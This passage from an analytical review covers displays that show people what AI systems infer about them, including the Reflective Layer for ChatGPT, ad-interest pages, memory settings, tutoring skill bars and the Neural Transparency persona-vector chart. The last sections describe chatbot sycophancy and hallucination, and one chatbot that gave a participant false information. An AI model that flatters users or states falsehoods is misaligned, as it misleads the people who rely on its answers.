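
The sensitivity score is based on *contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy which holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting where people shared it. Before scoring an inference, GPT-5.1 Chat must reason about the type of information, the social setting, whether the user would expect the inference, and what harm it could do if it became known. The score determines which inferences the user sees first, but Monteiro and colleagues do not treat it as a true measure of privacy. The 78 per cent confidence is also the model's own estimate, not a measured success rate.

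Users can view the inferences about them as a graph with links to the source messages, as a dashboard arranged by category, or as a list with the most sensitive first. For each participant, the pipeline analysed an average of 208 messages and produced an average of 411 inferences, or about two per message. GPT-5.1 Chat had instructions to look for inferences, so we can't tell from these figures how many ChatGPT forms in an ordinary conversation.

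Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that the Reflective Layer's inferences come from a separate pipeline, and that they cannot determine whether a deployed chatbot would form, keep or use them. A participant could therefore judge whether an inference about her was correct, but not whether ChatGPT had made it too. If an inference is wrong, the links to source messages let her see which message led to the mistake. TalkTuner's percentages don't show this. But the mistake is the pipeline's, and may have nothing to do with the answers ChatGPT has given her. The Reflective Layer shows what anyone with her chat history and a good language model could infer about her. That is useful to know for privacy, but it may differ from what ChatGPT infers.

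### How participants rated their inferences

The participants were between 18 and 54 years old, and 15 of the 18 used language models daily. After browsing for 15 to 20 minutes, each participant picked one inference that stood out in each category. The software then added the most sensitive of the remaining inferences in each category. This gave 215 inferences in total, 12 for each participant except one, who had 11. The participants rated each inference from 1 to 5 for accuracy, usefulness, intrusiveness, comfort, surprise and whether it represented something meaningful about them.

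Participants rated 77 per cent of the inferences as accurate (4 or 5). Their average comfort was 3.97, which is quite high given that the software had chosen half of the inferences because they were sensitive. In a questionnaire afterwards about their emotions, "interested" averaged 4.33, "afraid" 1.72 and "upset" 1.67. One participant compared the display to a journal and said it brought out patterns that reading the chat logs had not.

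The participants seem to have been more curious than pleased. "Interested", "attentive" and "alert" all averaged above 3.6, but the median participant scored only 3.20 across all five positive emotions, so the other two, "inspired" and "enthusiastic", were probably much lower. The high score for "alert" may not reflect a positive feeling either, since worried people can also be alert.

Curiosity probably outweighed distress for several reasons. Participants tended to find accurate inferences useful, and they were more comfortable with useful ones. One said she could put aside being "a little creeped out" if the system saved her time. Participants had also already chosen to give OpenAI these conversations. One described this as a violation he had consented to because he valued the help with his emails more. People willing to upload their chat history to a research tool also probably worry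 less about privacy than those who are not. Finally, participants only looked at the inferences, and nobody acted on them. Monteiro and colleagues measured emotions only after participants had seen the display, and had no comparison group, so the study cannot show whether the display changed how people felt about ChatGPT. They did not measure whether it changed how much people relied on ChatGPT's answers.

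Some reactions were also stronger than the averages suggest. Fourteen of the 18 participants gave at least one inference a comfort rating of 1 or 2. Comfort averaged 1.74 for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising, 3.17 for the 12 that they found intrusive but had expected, and 4.82 for the 82 with the lowest ratings on both. The effect of surprise is more informative than that of intrusiveness, which the questionnaire defined as a violation of personal boundaries and so would be expected to make people uncomfortable. One participant, on reading that she might be socially isolated, said "Oh, my God, it knows". She did not dispute the inference, but she had not expected her conversations to reveal it. Seeing inferences regularly might reduce this kind of shock, although people could also get used to being profiled.

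### Wrong pictures and unwanted uses

Some of the discomfort came from errors. Participants rated 22 of the 215 inferences as both inaccurate and uncomfortable. In one case the software treated a detail from a job description that the participant had pasted into ChatGPT as a fact about him. It gave another participant the wrong name because of unrelated content, and it inferred a habit from a third participant's single request. People paste in other people's documents, practise for roles and do homework with a chatbot, so a system that treats everything they type as self-description will often draw wrong conclusions about them.

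Accurate inferences could be unwelcome too. Fifteen made participants uncomfortable, including one about legal records related to a participant's gender identity. Another participant did not want the system to reveal his unpublished research. Participants thought the system did not need 23 of the 166 inferences they found accurate. One used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no reason for it to remember anything about her family. A better model would make fewer errors but probably more of these accurate, unwanted inferences. Participants wanted to correct the wrong inferences, but they often wanted to limit who could use the accurate ones.

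Their comfort depended strongly on the recipient, as these average ratings out of 5 show.

| Inferences | ChatGPT's provider, to improve conversations | Advertisers, to show relevant ads | Third-party apps, to act for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
| About relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |
| About interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |

Even the nine participants most concerned about privacy rated their comfort with the provider at 3.56 on average. Participants explained that they had chosen to deal with OpenAI and got something in return, which was not true of the advertisers and apps. When Monteiro and colleagues analysed all the ratings together, an inference's accuracy did not significantly predict comfort with any of the three recipients. Its usefulness to the chatbot predicted comfort with the provider and with apps, but not with advertisers.

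Each question combined a recipient with a purpose, so the ratings do not show whether people objected to the recipient or the purpose. It would be useful to know how people feel about a provider using inferences for advertising, especially since Monteiro and colleagues note that OpenAI has introduced ads based on conversations. The figures for apps are also uncertain. Participants gave apps and advertisers the same rating for 137 of the 215 inferences, and about half of the participants found the idea of an app acting on their behalf too abstract to judge separately.

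### Earlier displays: advertising profiles

Long before chatbots did, Google and Facebook showed users what had been inferred about them, on pages listing the interests used to target ads. In 2018 the Pew Research Center surveyed a representative sample of 963 American Facebook users and directed them to their own lists. *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (Hitlin, Rainie and Olmstead, 2019) reports that 74 per cent had not known the list existed. After seeing it, 59 per cent called it accurate and 27 per cent inaccurate, and 51 per cent were uncomfortable that Facebook had made it. The page had been available to all of them, so making a user model available is not enough to make people aware of it. A panel that is always beside the conversation avoids this problem.

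Farke, Balash and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?*, asked 170 people to look at up to nine of their own past searches, videos and map lookups and write down what interests Google would infer from them. This did not significantly change their concern about Google's data collection. Of these people, 133 then viewed Google's page showing the interests it had actually assigned to them, a median of 180 each. Surprisingly, their concern fell overall, with 46 lowering their rating, 12 raising it and 75 leaving it unchanged.

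Many of them had expected specific labels, such as "Minecraft" or the title of a Taylor Swift album, and were reassured to find broad ones such as "sports". Farke and colleagues call this the *generic paradox*. Each label seems harmless, but 180 of them together can describe a person quite precisely. If this explanation is right, the page made people less concerned without changing what Google knew. Some of the fall in concern may instead have come from a change in the questions, because the earlier ones were about the amount of information Google collects and the last one was about the interests it had assigned.

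Inaccuracy had opposite effects in the two studies. Twenty-one of Google's users said the errors made them less concerned, and one wrote that so much was wrong that "it doesn't matter". On Facebook, 78 per cent of those who found their list inaccurate were uncomfortable with it, compared with 48 per cent of those who found it accurate. These findings are compatible, since a false profile reveals less about people but they may still resent it. Chatbot users have less reason to dismiss errors, because a wrong user model can lead to a worse answer that the user may not notice, while a wrong advertising profile mostly leads to irrelevant ads.

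People also find explanations for entries that do not fit them. Rader, Hautea and Munasinghe (2020), in *I Have a Narrow Thought Process*, showed people what Google and Facebook had inferred about them. When an inference seemed implausible, participants often decided that it was out of date, that it came from a relative's activity, or that it would fit anyone of a similar age and background. They based these explanations on what they remembered doing on the platform. The explanations may sometimes have been right, but someone who can always find one will rarely conclude that the profile is wrong. The Reflective Layer's links improve on this because users can look up the source message instead of guessing.

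Pages that list a user's advertising interests can also fail to reflect how ads are chosen. Farke and colleagues cite an experiment by Datta and colleagues in which visits to certain websites changed the ads Google showed but not the interests listed on its page. Users who checked the page would not have learned why their ads had changed. A display generated separately from a chatbot's answers could likewise fail to show what shaped those answers.

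### A gauge that moved at random

All these studies asked people whether the inferences were accurate, but *Dice in the Black Box* (Springer, Hollis and Whittaker, 2018) gives a reason to be careful with their answers. Participants wrote about three recent events that had affected them emotionally. Beside the text was the "E-meter", a gauge that supposedly used an algorithm to judge how positive or negative the writing was, but actually moved up or down at random after every word of more than four letters. Because it ignored short words such as "the", it seemed to be picking out the meaningful ones.

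Participants gave the E-meter a median accuracy rating of 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate". The study had only 12 participants, and Springer and colleagues changed the system between the first four. The rating is also weaker evidence of misplaced trust than it seems, because a gauge that drifts at random to the positive or negative side will end up on the correct side for about half of its users, who then have some reason to call it accurate.

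More worryingly, some participants explained away evidence that the meter was wrong. One blamed himself for a poor reading, saying he had not given the algorithm enough to work with. Another first called the meter somewhat inaccurate because one of her three events had been negative, then talked herself into calling it "rather accurate". Three wrote as though the meter could detect real feelings that their words didn't show. One of them thought the text alone deserved a nearly neutral reading, but after the meter showed a very negative one, noted that it had been a hard week.

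Testing the meter did not protect people from this. One participant typed "father" and then "trust", saw the gauge rise both times, and concluded that the algorithm associated family and trust with good feelings. If rises and falls are equally likely, two rises in a row happen a quarter of the time. This participant had already decided that the meter was inaccurate, but still believed that an algorithm behind it reacted to the meaning of words.

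The experiment implies that users' agreement with a display of their user model is weak evidence that the display works. Monteiro and colleagues did not test whether participants would also accept inferences drawn from a stranger's chat history. If participants had rated 77 per cent of the inferences about themselves as accurate and 15 per cent of the stranger's, their judgments would be informative. If they had accepted 60 per cent of the stranger's, most of the apparent accuracy would come from statements that fit almost anybody. Participants did catch concrete errors, such as a wrong name, so they were not accepting everything, but a wrong name is much easier to reject than a statement about one's perseverance or communication style. TalkTuner's demographic estimates are easier to check because researchers can score them against facts such as the user's age.

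The problem also affects controls that let users correct their profiles. Springer and colleagues describe an earlier system by Warshaw and colleagues, KnowMe, which wrote personality descriptions from people's social media posts. Users could correct their descriptions but hesitated to, even when they disagreed with them. If people behave this way with chatbots, an unedited profile does not show that the user endorses it. Designers could help by making each reading easier to contradict. *What Are You Hiding?* (2018) describes a later version of the E-meter that used a real statistical model and highlighted words to show how each one contributed to the score. A user who saw "funeral" highlighted as a happy word would have a specific reason to doubt the score.

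### The memory pages of ChatGPT and Claude in late 2026

By October 2026, both ChatGPT and Claude had pages where users could see and change part of what the chatbot stored about them. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's own instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. A "memory summary" gives an overview of what it may use. Users can type in a correction, highlight a passage to correct it, or in some cases select "Don't mention this again". Below an answer, ChatGPT may also list sources that helped personalise it, such as an old chat or an email. Users can open these and mark them as relevant or not relevant.

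The source list resembles the Reflective Layer's links but has the advantage of being part of the system that wrote the answer. However, OpenAI warns that the list may not include every factor that shaped a response. The memory summary may also omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. If a user finds nothing about her health in the summary, ChatGPT may still use information about it.

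The summary is less exact than the list of saved memories it replaced for many users. OpenAI's original announcement, *memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, described specific memories that users could view and delete. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that the change had disrupted his use of the old list to configure the chatbot. OpenAI lets some users switch back to the list. A list is easier to check and edit, but a summary that keeps changing may be closer to how the newer system works.

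To remove a fact completely from ChatGPT, a user has to delete it everywhere it appears, including in files and connected apps. A memory saved from a chat may remain after she deletes the chat, and deleting the memory does not delete the chat. "Don't mention this again" only reduces future references to a fact and leaves its source in place. This could reduce transparency if the fact still influenced answers, because the user would lose the references that had alerted her to it.

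Anthropic organises Claude's memory by topic. According to its help pages, Claude saves topics during a conversation and typically remembers things like the user's job, projects, contacts and preferred style of communication. Users can edit the topics in the settings, as Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory* describes. By default, Anthropic excludes sensitive subjects such as health, ethnicity, religion, politics and gender identity, but users can choose to include them. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* lists government identification numbers, criminal history and immigration status among the things that Claude will not save regardless of the settings. Memory is on by default for individual users, including those with free accounts.

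These settings mainly control what the chatbot stores, and it can infer things about a user without storing them. If Alice asks Claude for help with her sick-leave email, the default settings should keep her health out of its memory, but the model can still infer things about her health while writing the email. In ChatGPT, she could delete a remembered statement that she is often ill, but if she kept the old chats about her fever and left memory on, the system could infer this from them again. To prevent this, she would have to find and delete the messages that support the inference, and the memory summary is not guaranteed to show her which ones they are.

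## Teaching software that shows pupils its estimate of their knowledge

The studies of TalkTuner and the Reflective Layer mostly recorded what people thought of a display. Researchers who build teaching software have also tested whether people who see a display learn more. A tutoring program keeps a *learner model*, a user model that mainly estimates what a pupil knows, and many programs use it to choose her exercises. An *open learner model* shows her this estimate, usually as skill bars that fill as she practises. Because pupils sit exams, researchers can check whether the display helped and whether the estimate was accurate.

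### How a tutor estimates what a pupil knows

A program cannot observe a skill directly, since a pupil may guess the right answer or slip up on something she knows. Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method Corbett and Anderson published in 1995, accounts for both possibilities. It is closely associated with Carnegie Mellon University's cognitive tutors. *Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) describes these tutors as problem-solving environments built around models of the knowledge students are acquiring.

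For each skill, the tutor stores *k*, the probability that the pupil has learned it. It also needs the probability *s* that a pupil who has the skill slips, the probability *g* that one who lacks it guesses right, and the probability *t* that she learns it while working on the problem. After a right answer, Bayes' rule gives

k′ = k(1 − s) / [k(1 − s) + (1 − k)g]

and the tutor then adds the chance that she has just learned the skill:

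new k = k′ + (1 − k′)t

Suppose a pupil's bar stands at 40 per cent, with a slip rate of 0.1, a guess rate of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.15. If she answers correctly, k′ is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75, and the learning step brings the bar to 79 per cent. If she answers wrongly, k′ is instead ks / [ks + (1 − k)(1 − g)] = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.48), or about 0.08, and the learning step brings the bar to 22 per cent. A second correct answer would raise the bar from 79 to 95 per cent, at which point a tutor might count the skill as mastered and stop setting problems on it.

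The pupil sees the bar but not the assumptions behind it. If the guess rate were 0.5, as for a true-or-false question, her first right answer would have raised the bar to only 61 per cent. The standard version also assumes that pupils never forget, so a bar that was full in June will still be full in September.

Some programs use simpler methods. OLMlets, a University of Birmingham system, bases each bar on the student's last five answers, so they can check the bar by counting. Knowledge tracing is harder to check, but when a tutor also uses *k* to decide what the pupil practises next, the bar is designed to show the same estimate the tutor acts on. A tutor's designers, unlike TalkTuner's, already know where the estimate is and what it does, so they only have to find out whether it is right about the pupil.

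### Displays that pupils can edit or negotiate

Some open learner models let pupils see the estimate but not change it. *Open Learner Models and Learning Analytics Dashboards* (Bodily, Kay and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 107 open learner models and found that 42 accepted user input that affected the estimate.

The simplest way to let pupils correct the estimate is to accept whatever they say. This works for age in TalkTuner, where users can overrule the estimate because they know how old they are. But a pupil is a less reliable judge of whether she can solve equations, and a bored pupil could claim to have mastered every skill to avoid the practice. Other systems therefore treat the pupil's opinion as one piece of evidence alongside her answers, or have her negotiate the estimate with the software.

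*Visualising alignment to support students’ judgment of confidence in open learner models* (Al-Shanfari, Demmans Epp and colleagues, 2020) describes several negotiated models. Mr Collins, a system from 1995, showed its assessment of the student next to her own confidence in her answers, on a scale from "very unsure" to "very sure". Either the student or the system could start a discussion to settle a difference. CALMsystem showed the two views with smiley faces and text, and students could negotiate with it through a chatbot. ViSMod drew concepts as nodes whose colour and size represented the student's level, and prompted her to clarify when the sources disagreed.

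Negotiation is supposed to make the program's estimate more accurate and also make the student think about what she knows. Al-Shanfari and colleagues cite earlier work in which negotiating with a chatbot made students' self-assessments more accurate. Agreement between a student and a program is not enough to show accuracy, though. They may agree because she has learned something about herself, because she has given in, or because her arguments have led the program to overestimate her knowledge, and researchers can only distinguish these cases with a separate test.

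### Two experiments with an equation tutor

The most informative experiments come from Carnegie Mellon. In *Supporting Students’ Self-Regulated Learning with an Open Learner Model*, Long and Aleven (2013) randomly assigned 62 seventh-grade pupils from one teacher's classes in Pittsburgh to four versions of a tutor for linear equations. The versions differed in whether they had an open learner model and in whether pupils chose the level of their next problem or worked through the five levels in order. The pupils used the tutor for five 41-minute class periods and took a paper test before and after.

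After each problem, the pupil had to rate from 1 to 7 how well she could solve problems at that level, say whether she had mastered it, and pick her weakest skill before she could click "View My Skills". The skill bars then moved from their old positions to their new ones, which gave her feedback on her self-assessment. A second screen summarised her progress at each level.

The table gives average test scores in per cent, combining the versions with and without a choice of problem. The paper tests had seven equations to solve and 12 true-or-false questions about concepts.

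| | Equations, before | Equations, after | Concepts, before | Concepts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the display | 50 | 70 | 48 | 53 |
| Without the display | 42 | 63 | 41 | 41 |

On the final test, pupils with the display did significantly better overall and on the concept questions, but not on the equations. Long and Aleven knew of no earlier experiment in which people learned significantly more with an open learner model than without one.

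The scores in the table support that claim less strongly than the significance tests do. Long and Aleven compared the final scores without adjusting for the first test, and the pupils with the display had started ahead, although not significantly. Both groups improved by about 20 points on the equations. On the concept questions, pupils with the display gained about 5 points and the others gained nothing. However, guessing on true-or-false questions yields about 50 per cent, and no group averaged more than 54. The analysis covered only the 56 pupils who finished all five levels, so it may have left out some of those who struggled most.

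The tutor's logs provide some further evidence for the display. Pupils who had it needed significantly less help, measured as hints and wrong attempts per step. The figure was 0.26 or 0.27 in the two groups with the display, 0.32 in the group that only chose its problems, and 0.53 in the group with neither. But the experiment cannot show that the bars were responsible for any benefit, because the pupils who saw them also had to assess themselves after every problem, which might have helped as much on its own. Long and Aleven emphasise this reflection in explaining the result.

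The experiment also allows the bars to be compared with test scores. The tutor had judged that all 56 pupils had mastered every skill, yet they scored only about 66 per cent on equations of the types they had practised. The pupils' own ratings were closer on average, with a mean of 5.27 out of 7 on the final test, or 71 per cent if 1 means no confidence and 7 means certainty. Accumulated errors may explain part of the gap between full bars and test scores, since a pupil who gets each step right nine times in ten will complete a four-step equation without error only 66 per cent of the time. Even so, a pupil who saw a full bar could easily have expected a better score.

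In a second experiment with the tutor, involving roughly 240 pupils, the display had no significant effect on learning overall. But among pupils who shared control over the choice of problems with the tutor, those who saw the display learned significantly better equation-solving skills than those who didn't. This makes sense, because information about weak points is more useful to pupils who can choose what to practise than to pupils whose problems come in a fixed order. However, the first experiment had found no such interaction, and the researchers had predicted that the display would help by itself, so another experiment would need to confirm the explanation.

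### Effects on weaker students and on self-assessment

A display might help some students more than others. Mitrovic and Martin (2007), in *Evaluating the Effect of Open Student Models on Self-Assessment*, studied skill bars in two university tutors. SQL-Tutor teaches a database query language, and KERMIT teaches database design. SQL-Tutor showed the bars when students asked for them or chose a new problem, while KERMIT always kept a summary on screen. Less able students who could see their models did significantly better than students of similar ability who could not. Mitrovic and Martin also report that the displays can help students learn to choose better problems.

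The benefit to weaker students is plausible because they tend to judge their own knowledge less accurately, and so have more to learn from the bars. But in an earlier experiment with SQL-Tutor, published by Mitrovic and Martin in 2002, the display made no significant difference to the whole group's final scores, and an advantage appeared only among the less able students. Researchers who divide a class by ability after finding no overall effect are more likely to find a difference by chance. Designers therefore have good reason to test the display on weaker students before expecting it to help them.

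Open learner models are also supposed to help pupils judge their own knowledge more accurately. Long and Aleven measured this by asking pupils how confident they were about each equation before they tried to solve it. They converted the rating to a number *c* between 0 and 1, scored the answer *p* on the same scale, and averaged (c − p)² over the equations, so a lower average means more accurate judgement. A pupil who was 60 per cent confident and then solved the equation would get (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 for it. On the final test, the average was about 0.13 with the display and 0.14 without it, and the difference was not significant.

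That fits poorly with the theory behind the display, which holds that pupils learn more because they assess themselves more accurately. Long and Aleven suggest that these pupils were already fairly accurate, since an equation with more terms or with parentheses looks harder and usually is. Even years of seeing the bars may not make pupils' self-assessments accurate. Long and Aleven surveyed and interviewed high-school students who had used a cognitive tutor for at least three years. The students watched the bars closely and felt encouraged when the bars moved, but their self-assessments still differed significantly from the tutor's.

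Results have been better among university students. Somyürek and Brusilovsky (2015), in *Impact of Open Social Student Modeling on Self-Assessment of Performance*, followed graduate students in a database course for 11 weeks and found that an open model improved their self-assessment, with or without comparisons with other students. Students may find it harder to judge by looking at a database problem whether they can solve it, so a display could help them more.

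Al-Shanfari and colleagues tested a version of OLMlets that showed students their own confidence alongside the program's measure of their performance. Students chose one of four levels of confidence for each answer. One design showed confidence and performance as separate bars. If a student felt very sure about five answers and got two right, she would see one full bar and another at 40 per cent. The other design combined them in a single bar whose colour became more transparent as the two diverged. Students who could see both confidence and performance became better at judging what they knew, and their performance also improved, particularly among low achievers. This was a quasi-experiment in a real class, so it is weaker evidence of cause than Long and Aleven's study, which used random assignment. But the display has a clear advantage over ordinary skill bars, because the student records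 her confidence before seeing the program's estimate and cannot easily persuade herself afterwards that she had agreed with it all along.

### How many systems researchers have tested

Bodily and colleagues reviewed 107 open learner models, of which 80 had been evaluated in some way and 42 in a real class as part of normal coursework. These evaluations include usability tests and opinion surveys as well as randomised experiments. The review does not report how many studies measured learning, so 80 is an upper limit on the number of systems with such a study, and the true number is probably much lower. Only 12 of the systems were evaluated in secondary education, compared with 58 in colleges and universities. The review covered papers that introduced a new system or version, so it may miss later experiments on existing ones.

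An experiment with a control group may not show whether a display is better than none. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Multiple Open Student Models in EER-Tutor*, Duan, Mitrovic and Churcher (2010) gave one group skill bars and let another also view the same information as a list, a hierarchy or a map of concepts. Both groups had an open learner model, so the experiment compared ways of displaying it.

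Recent studies continue to combine displays with choice. *Exploring shared control in upper primary school learners* (2025) describes 98 fifth-grade pupils who practised three mathematics topics with an app that showed their progress and let them change the difficulty. Some never changed it, some moved mainly towards harder or easier problems, and others switched often. They seemed to choose difficulties that suited them, and they learned, but the study had no comparison group, so they might have learned as much without the app. Borchers, Ooge and colleagues (2025) interviewed six middle-school students about homework software that displayed skill mastery, offered different degrees of control and explained what would happen if students chose differently. Such interviews can help designers decide what to build but cannot measure its effect on learning.

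### Why the results may not carry over to chatbots

A skill bar can show a pupil a gap in her knowledge. For example, she may believe that she understands equations with parentheses, see a low bar, and practise them. She already knows her gender and family income, so a chatbot's guesses at these can show her only something about the chatbot, such as that it may be tailoring its advice to someone unlike her. Better exam results from skill bars are therefore no evidence that a demographic panel would help people make better decisions.

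If a pupil disputes teaching software's estimate of her algebra, either she or the software may be wrong, and she can solve another equation to find out. But a user who disputes a chatbot's estimate of her gender is right, and only needs to correct it. Teaching software also has better evidence, because it sets problems designed to reveal particular skills and has the correct answers to them, while a chatbot relies on whatever its user happens to mention.

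Some parts of a chatbot's user model are more like a skill bar, in that they can show users something they didn't know about themselves. A programmer may misjudge her own ability, and seeing that the chatbot classifies her as a beginner could lead her to study or ask for a fuller explanation. Users of the Reflective Layer might also have been unaware of the behavioural patterns it showed them. But unlike programming ability, a tendency to avoid conflict can't be checked against a test, so users may not be able to tell whether an unfamiliar inference of that kind is an insight or a mistake.

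A language-model tutor could also show skill bars. But if a separate program calculated the bars, the language model might still explain fractions as though the pupil had never seen them, even if her bar showed that she knew them well.

The experiments with tutors also measured learning and self-assessment, not whether pupils relied on the software's estimates appropriately, so they do not show what pupils do when a bar misstates their knowledge. To find out, an experimenter could set some bars too high and others too low, let pupils choose what to practise, and count how often they followed a bar that their own answers contradicted.

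## Neural Transparency: showing a chatbot's predicted traits to the person designing it

Neural Transparency, a system from the MIT Media Lab, shows a system model, whereas skill bars and demographic panels show a user model. It predicts how empathetic, honest or funny a chatbot will be, and shows this to the person designing it, who needs no technical training, before the first conversation. On platforms such as Character.AI, people create chatbots by writing a *system prompt*, the instructions that a language model receives before any user types a message. A prompt can have unintended effects. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, warn that asking a chatbot to "be supportive" might produce *sycophancy*, a tendency to flatter and agree, so that it never challenges harmful ideas.

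### From contrasting prompts to a persona vector

The predictions come from *persona vectors*, directions in a network's activations that correspond to traits. TalkTuner's team found its directions by training linear probes. Karny and colleagues used a simpler calculation, averaging the activations for responses that express a trait and subtracting the average for responses that express its opposite.

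For empathy, they had Claude Haiku 3.5, a small Anthropic model, write five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair asking for empathy and the other for detachment. Haiku also wrote 40 situations, such as a close friend losing a job. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model behind the participants' chatbots, responded to every situation under all ten prompts, which gave 400 responses. GPT-4.1-mini then rated each response for empathy from 0 to 100. The team kept responses to the empathetic prompts only if they scored above 50, and responses to the detached prompts only if they scored below 50. They averaged the activations over each remaining response and then over each group:

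b = (average for empathetic responses) − (average for detached responses)

Both groups cover the same situations, so the subject matter largely cancels out, but any other consistent difference between them remains in the vector. If the empathetic responses were also longer, for example, the "empathy" direction would partly measure length.

The team did the same for sociality, encouragement, funniness, formality, sycophancy, toxicity and hallucination (stating false things as fact). The display labels both ends of each of the eight dimensions, such as "sycophantic" and "honest", for a total of 16 labels.

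### From the vector to a percentage

When someone submits a system prompt, the software records Llama's activations, *a*, at the last piece of text in the prompt. It then projects them onto the persona vector:

s = a·b / ‖b‖

Here a·b is a weighted sum, as in TalkTuner's probes, and ‖b‖ is the length of the persona vector. The scores still differed widely in scale between traits, so the team divided by the length again. In their follow-up paper, they write this as a single formula, a·b / ‖b‖², which gives the projection as a multiple of the persona vector.

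Real activations have thousands of entries, but this invented example uses two. If the average is (4, 3) for empathetic responses and (1, −1) for detached ones, subtracting the second from the first gives b = (3, 4), which has length 5. If a user's prompt produces a = (6, 2), then a·b = 18 + 8 = 26. Dividing by 5 gives 5.2, and dividing by 5 again gives 1.04. For a colder prompt with a = (2, −4), a·b is −10, and the two divisions give −2 and −0.4.

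To put all the traits on one scale, the team had Haiku write prompts that expressed each trait, or its opposite, as strongly as possible. The software divides positive scores by the highest score among these prompts, and negative scores by the absolute value of the lowest. If the highest score is 1.6 and the lowest is −0.8, the first prompt in the example is rated 65 per cent "empathetic" and the second 50 per cent "unempathetic".

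A score of zero does not necessarily mean neutral, because the formula measures from the origin of the activation space, which may not lie midway between empathetic and detached responses. In the example, the point halfway between the two group averages is (2.5, 1), which scores 11.5/25 = 0.46. The chart would show this as 29 per cent "empathetic". Subtracting the halfway point's score would correct this, but the published method does not include that step.

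Karny and colleagues also found that shorter prompts produced larger scores than longer ones with the same meaning. They set the limits using prompts of one to five sentences but applied them to prompts of every length. A user who added a sentence to clarify her request could therefore see a trait shrink on the chart even though she was still asking for just as much of it.

The chart is a *sunburst*, a circle with two rings around an avatar that the user has chosen. The inner ring groups the labels into three sectors, green for desirable traits, red for potentially harmful ones and grey for neutral ones. The outer ring has a wedge for each label, and a higher score makes the wedge extend further outward. Pointing at a wedge shows a short description and the percentage, and highlights the opposite trait. The team chose a circle over a list because people give more weight to whatever is at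 the top of a list, and because the jagged outline gives an impression of the whole personality at a glance.

### The experiment with 80 designers

Karny and colleagues recruited 80 people in the United States through the recruitment site Prolific and asked them to design a chatbot companion that could provide emotional support through difficult times. After writing a system prompt of at least 100 characters, participants predicted their chatbot's score from 0 to 10 on each of the eight dimensions and said how much they trusted it. The 42 people randomly assigned to the chart group then generated and viewed the chart, while the other 38 saw a list of trait definitions. Everyone had ten minutes to chat with the chatbot and could go back to revise the prompt, although this erased the conversation. A final questionnaire asked about trust, satisfaction and confidence in predicting unintended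 behaviour.

Participants predicted the trait scores only before seeing the chart, so the results show how well people can anticipate the scores unaided, but not whether the chart improves their predictions. On the questionnaire, the two groups did not differ significantly in how confident they felt about predicting unintended behaviour.

### What "misjudged" means here

In the best-known result, participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits. The team left out the sixteenth, "toxic", because no prompt activated it. The table shows the 11 differences as effect sizes, each calculated as the average gap between prediction and score divided by the standard deviation of the gaps.

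| Dimension | Predicted too high | Predicted too low |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Empathetic, 0.74 | |
| Encouragement | Encouraging, 1.19 | |
| Hallucination | Factual, 0.98 | |
| Sycophancy | Honest, 1.06 | Sycophantic, 0.42 |
| Funniness | Funny, 1.04 | Serious, 1.82 |
| Formality | Casual, 1.06 | Formal, 0.35 |
| Sociality | Antisocial, 0.23 | |
| Toxicity | | Respectful, 0.29 |

(The paper prints 0.17 for "respectful", but its own test statistic implies 0.29.)

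These 11 mistakes are not independent, because each participant made only eight ratings. Someone who overestimates her chatbot's honesty will usually also underestimate its sycophancy, and the analysis counts both errors. Still, each of the eight dimensions has at least one significant gap.

Karny and colleagues interpret the results as an optimism bias, in which people overestimate desirable traits and underestimate undesirable ones. Participants did overestimate honesty and underestimate sycophancy. But the largest gap was for "serious", which the team classed as neutral, and participants underestimated "respectful", a desirable trait.

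In an interview on MIT's *3 Questions* (2026), Pataranutaporn described the result as people incorrectly predicting their chatbot's personality. That goes further than the data, which compare the predictions with a score computed from Llama's activations. The size of the score depends on the limits the team chose. Suppose a designer rates her chatbot 9 out of 10 for empathy, which converts to 0.8 with 5 as the midpoint. If her prompt has the score of 1.04 from the earlier example, the chart shows 0.65 and she counts as having overestimated. Had Haiku's strongest empathetic prompt scored 1.3 instead of 1.6, the chart would have shown 0.8, matching her prediction. An off-centre zero point would likewise make everybody appear to have erred in the same direction. Karny and colleagues also note that converting a coarse rating scale may have made the predictions look more extreme than people meant.

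The correlations are more informative because they depend much less on these choices. People's predictions correlated positively with the scores for all 15 traits (0.68 for empathy). Those who expected an especially empathetic chatbot had generally written prompts that scored high for empathy. People seem to have understood fairly well which instructions increase a trait, and their predictions seem to have differed from the software's scores mainly in how strong the trait would be.

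### How well the score predicts behaviour

A gap between the designer's prediction and the score shows that the designer was wrong only if the score is a good guide to the chatbot's behavior. To check the scores, the team had Haiku write 25 system prompts for each dimension, five at each of five requested levels. They then measured how closely the scores followed the levels using R², the share of the variation in scores that a linear fit to the requested levels explains.

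R² was between 0.73 and 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, about 0.56 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.34 for hallucination. Karny and colleagues suggest that hallucination is harder to elicit consistently than an emotional trait. It also depends heavily on what the user asks, which a reading of the system prompt can't capture. The "truthful" and "honest" wedges are among the least reliable on the chart, yet they matter most to someone deciding whether to believe the chatbot. The R² values may be somewhat too high, because the team calculated them on the same prompts it used to choose which layer of the network to read, and it chose the layer with the highest average R².

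More importantly, this check ends before the chatbot has replied to anyone, so it shows only that a prompt written to request a lot of empathy produces a high empathy score. A program that counted words such as "compassion" in the prompt might pass the same test, just as Garg's text classifier matched TalkTuner's probes. To show that the score predicts behaviour, the team could have asked people to rate the chatbots' replies in the recorded conversations and compared those ratings with the scores, but they report no such comparison. One participant's experience does support the chart. This person had explicitly asked for truth and honesty, saw that neither was prioritised in the chart, and then received false information from the chatbot.

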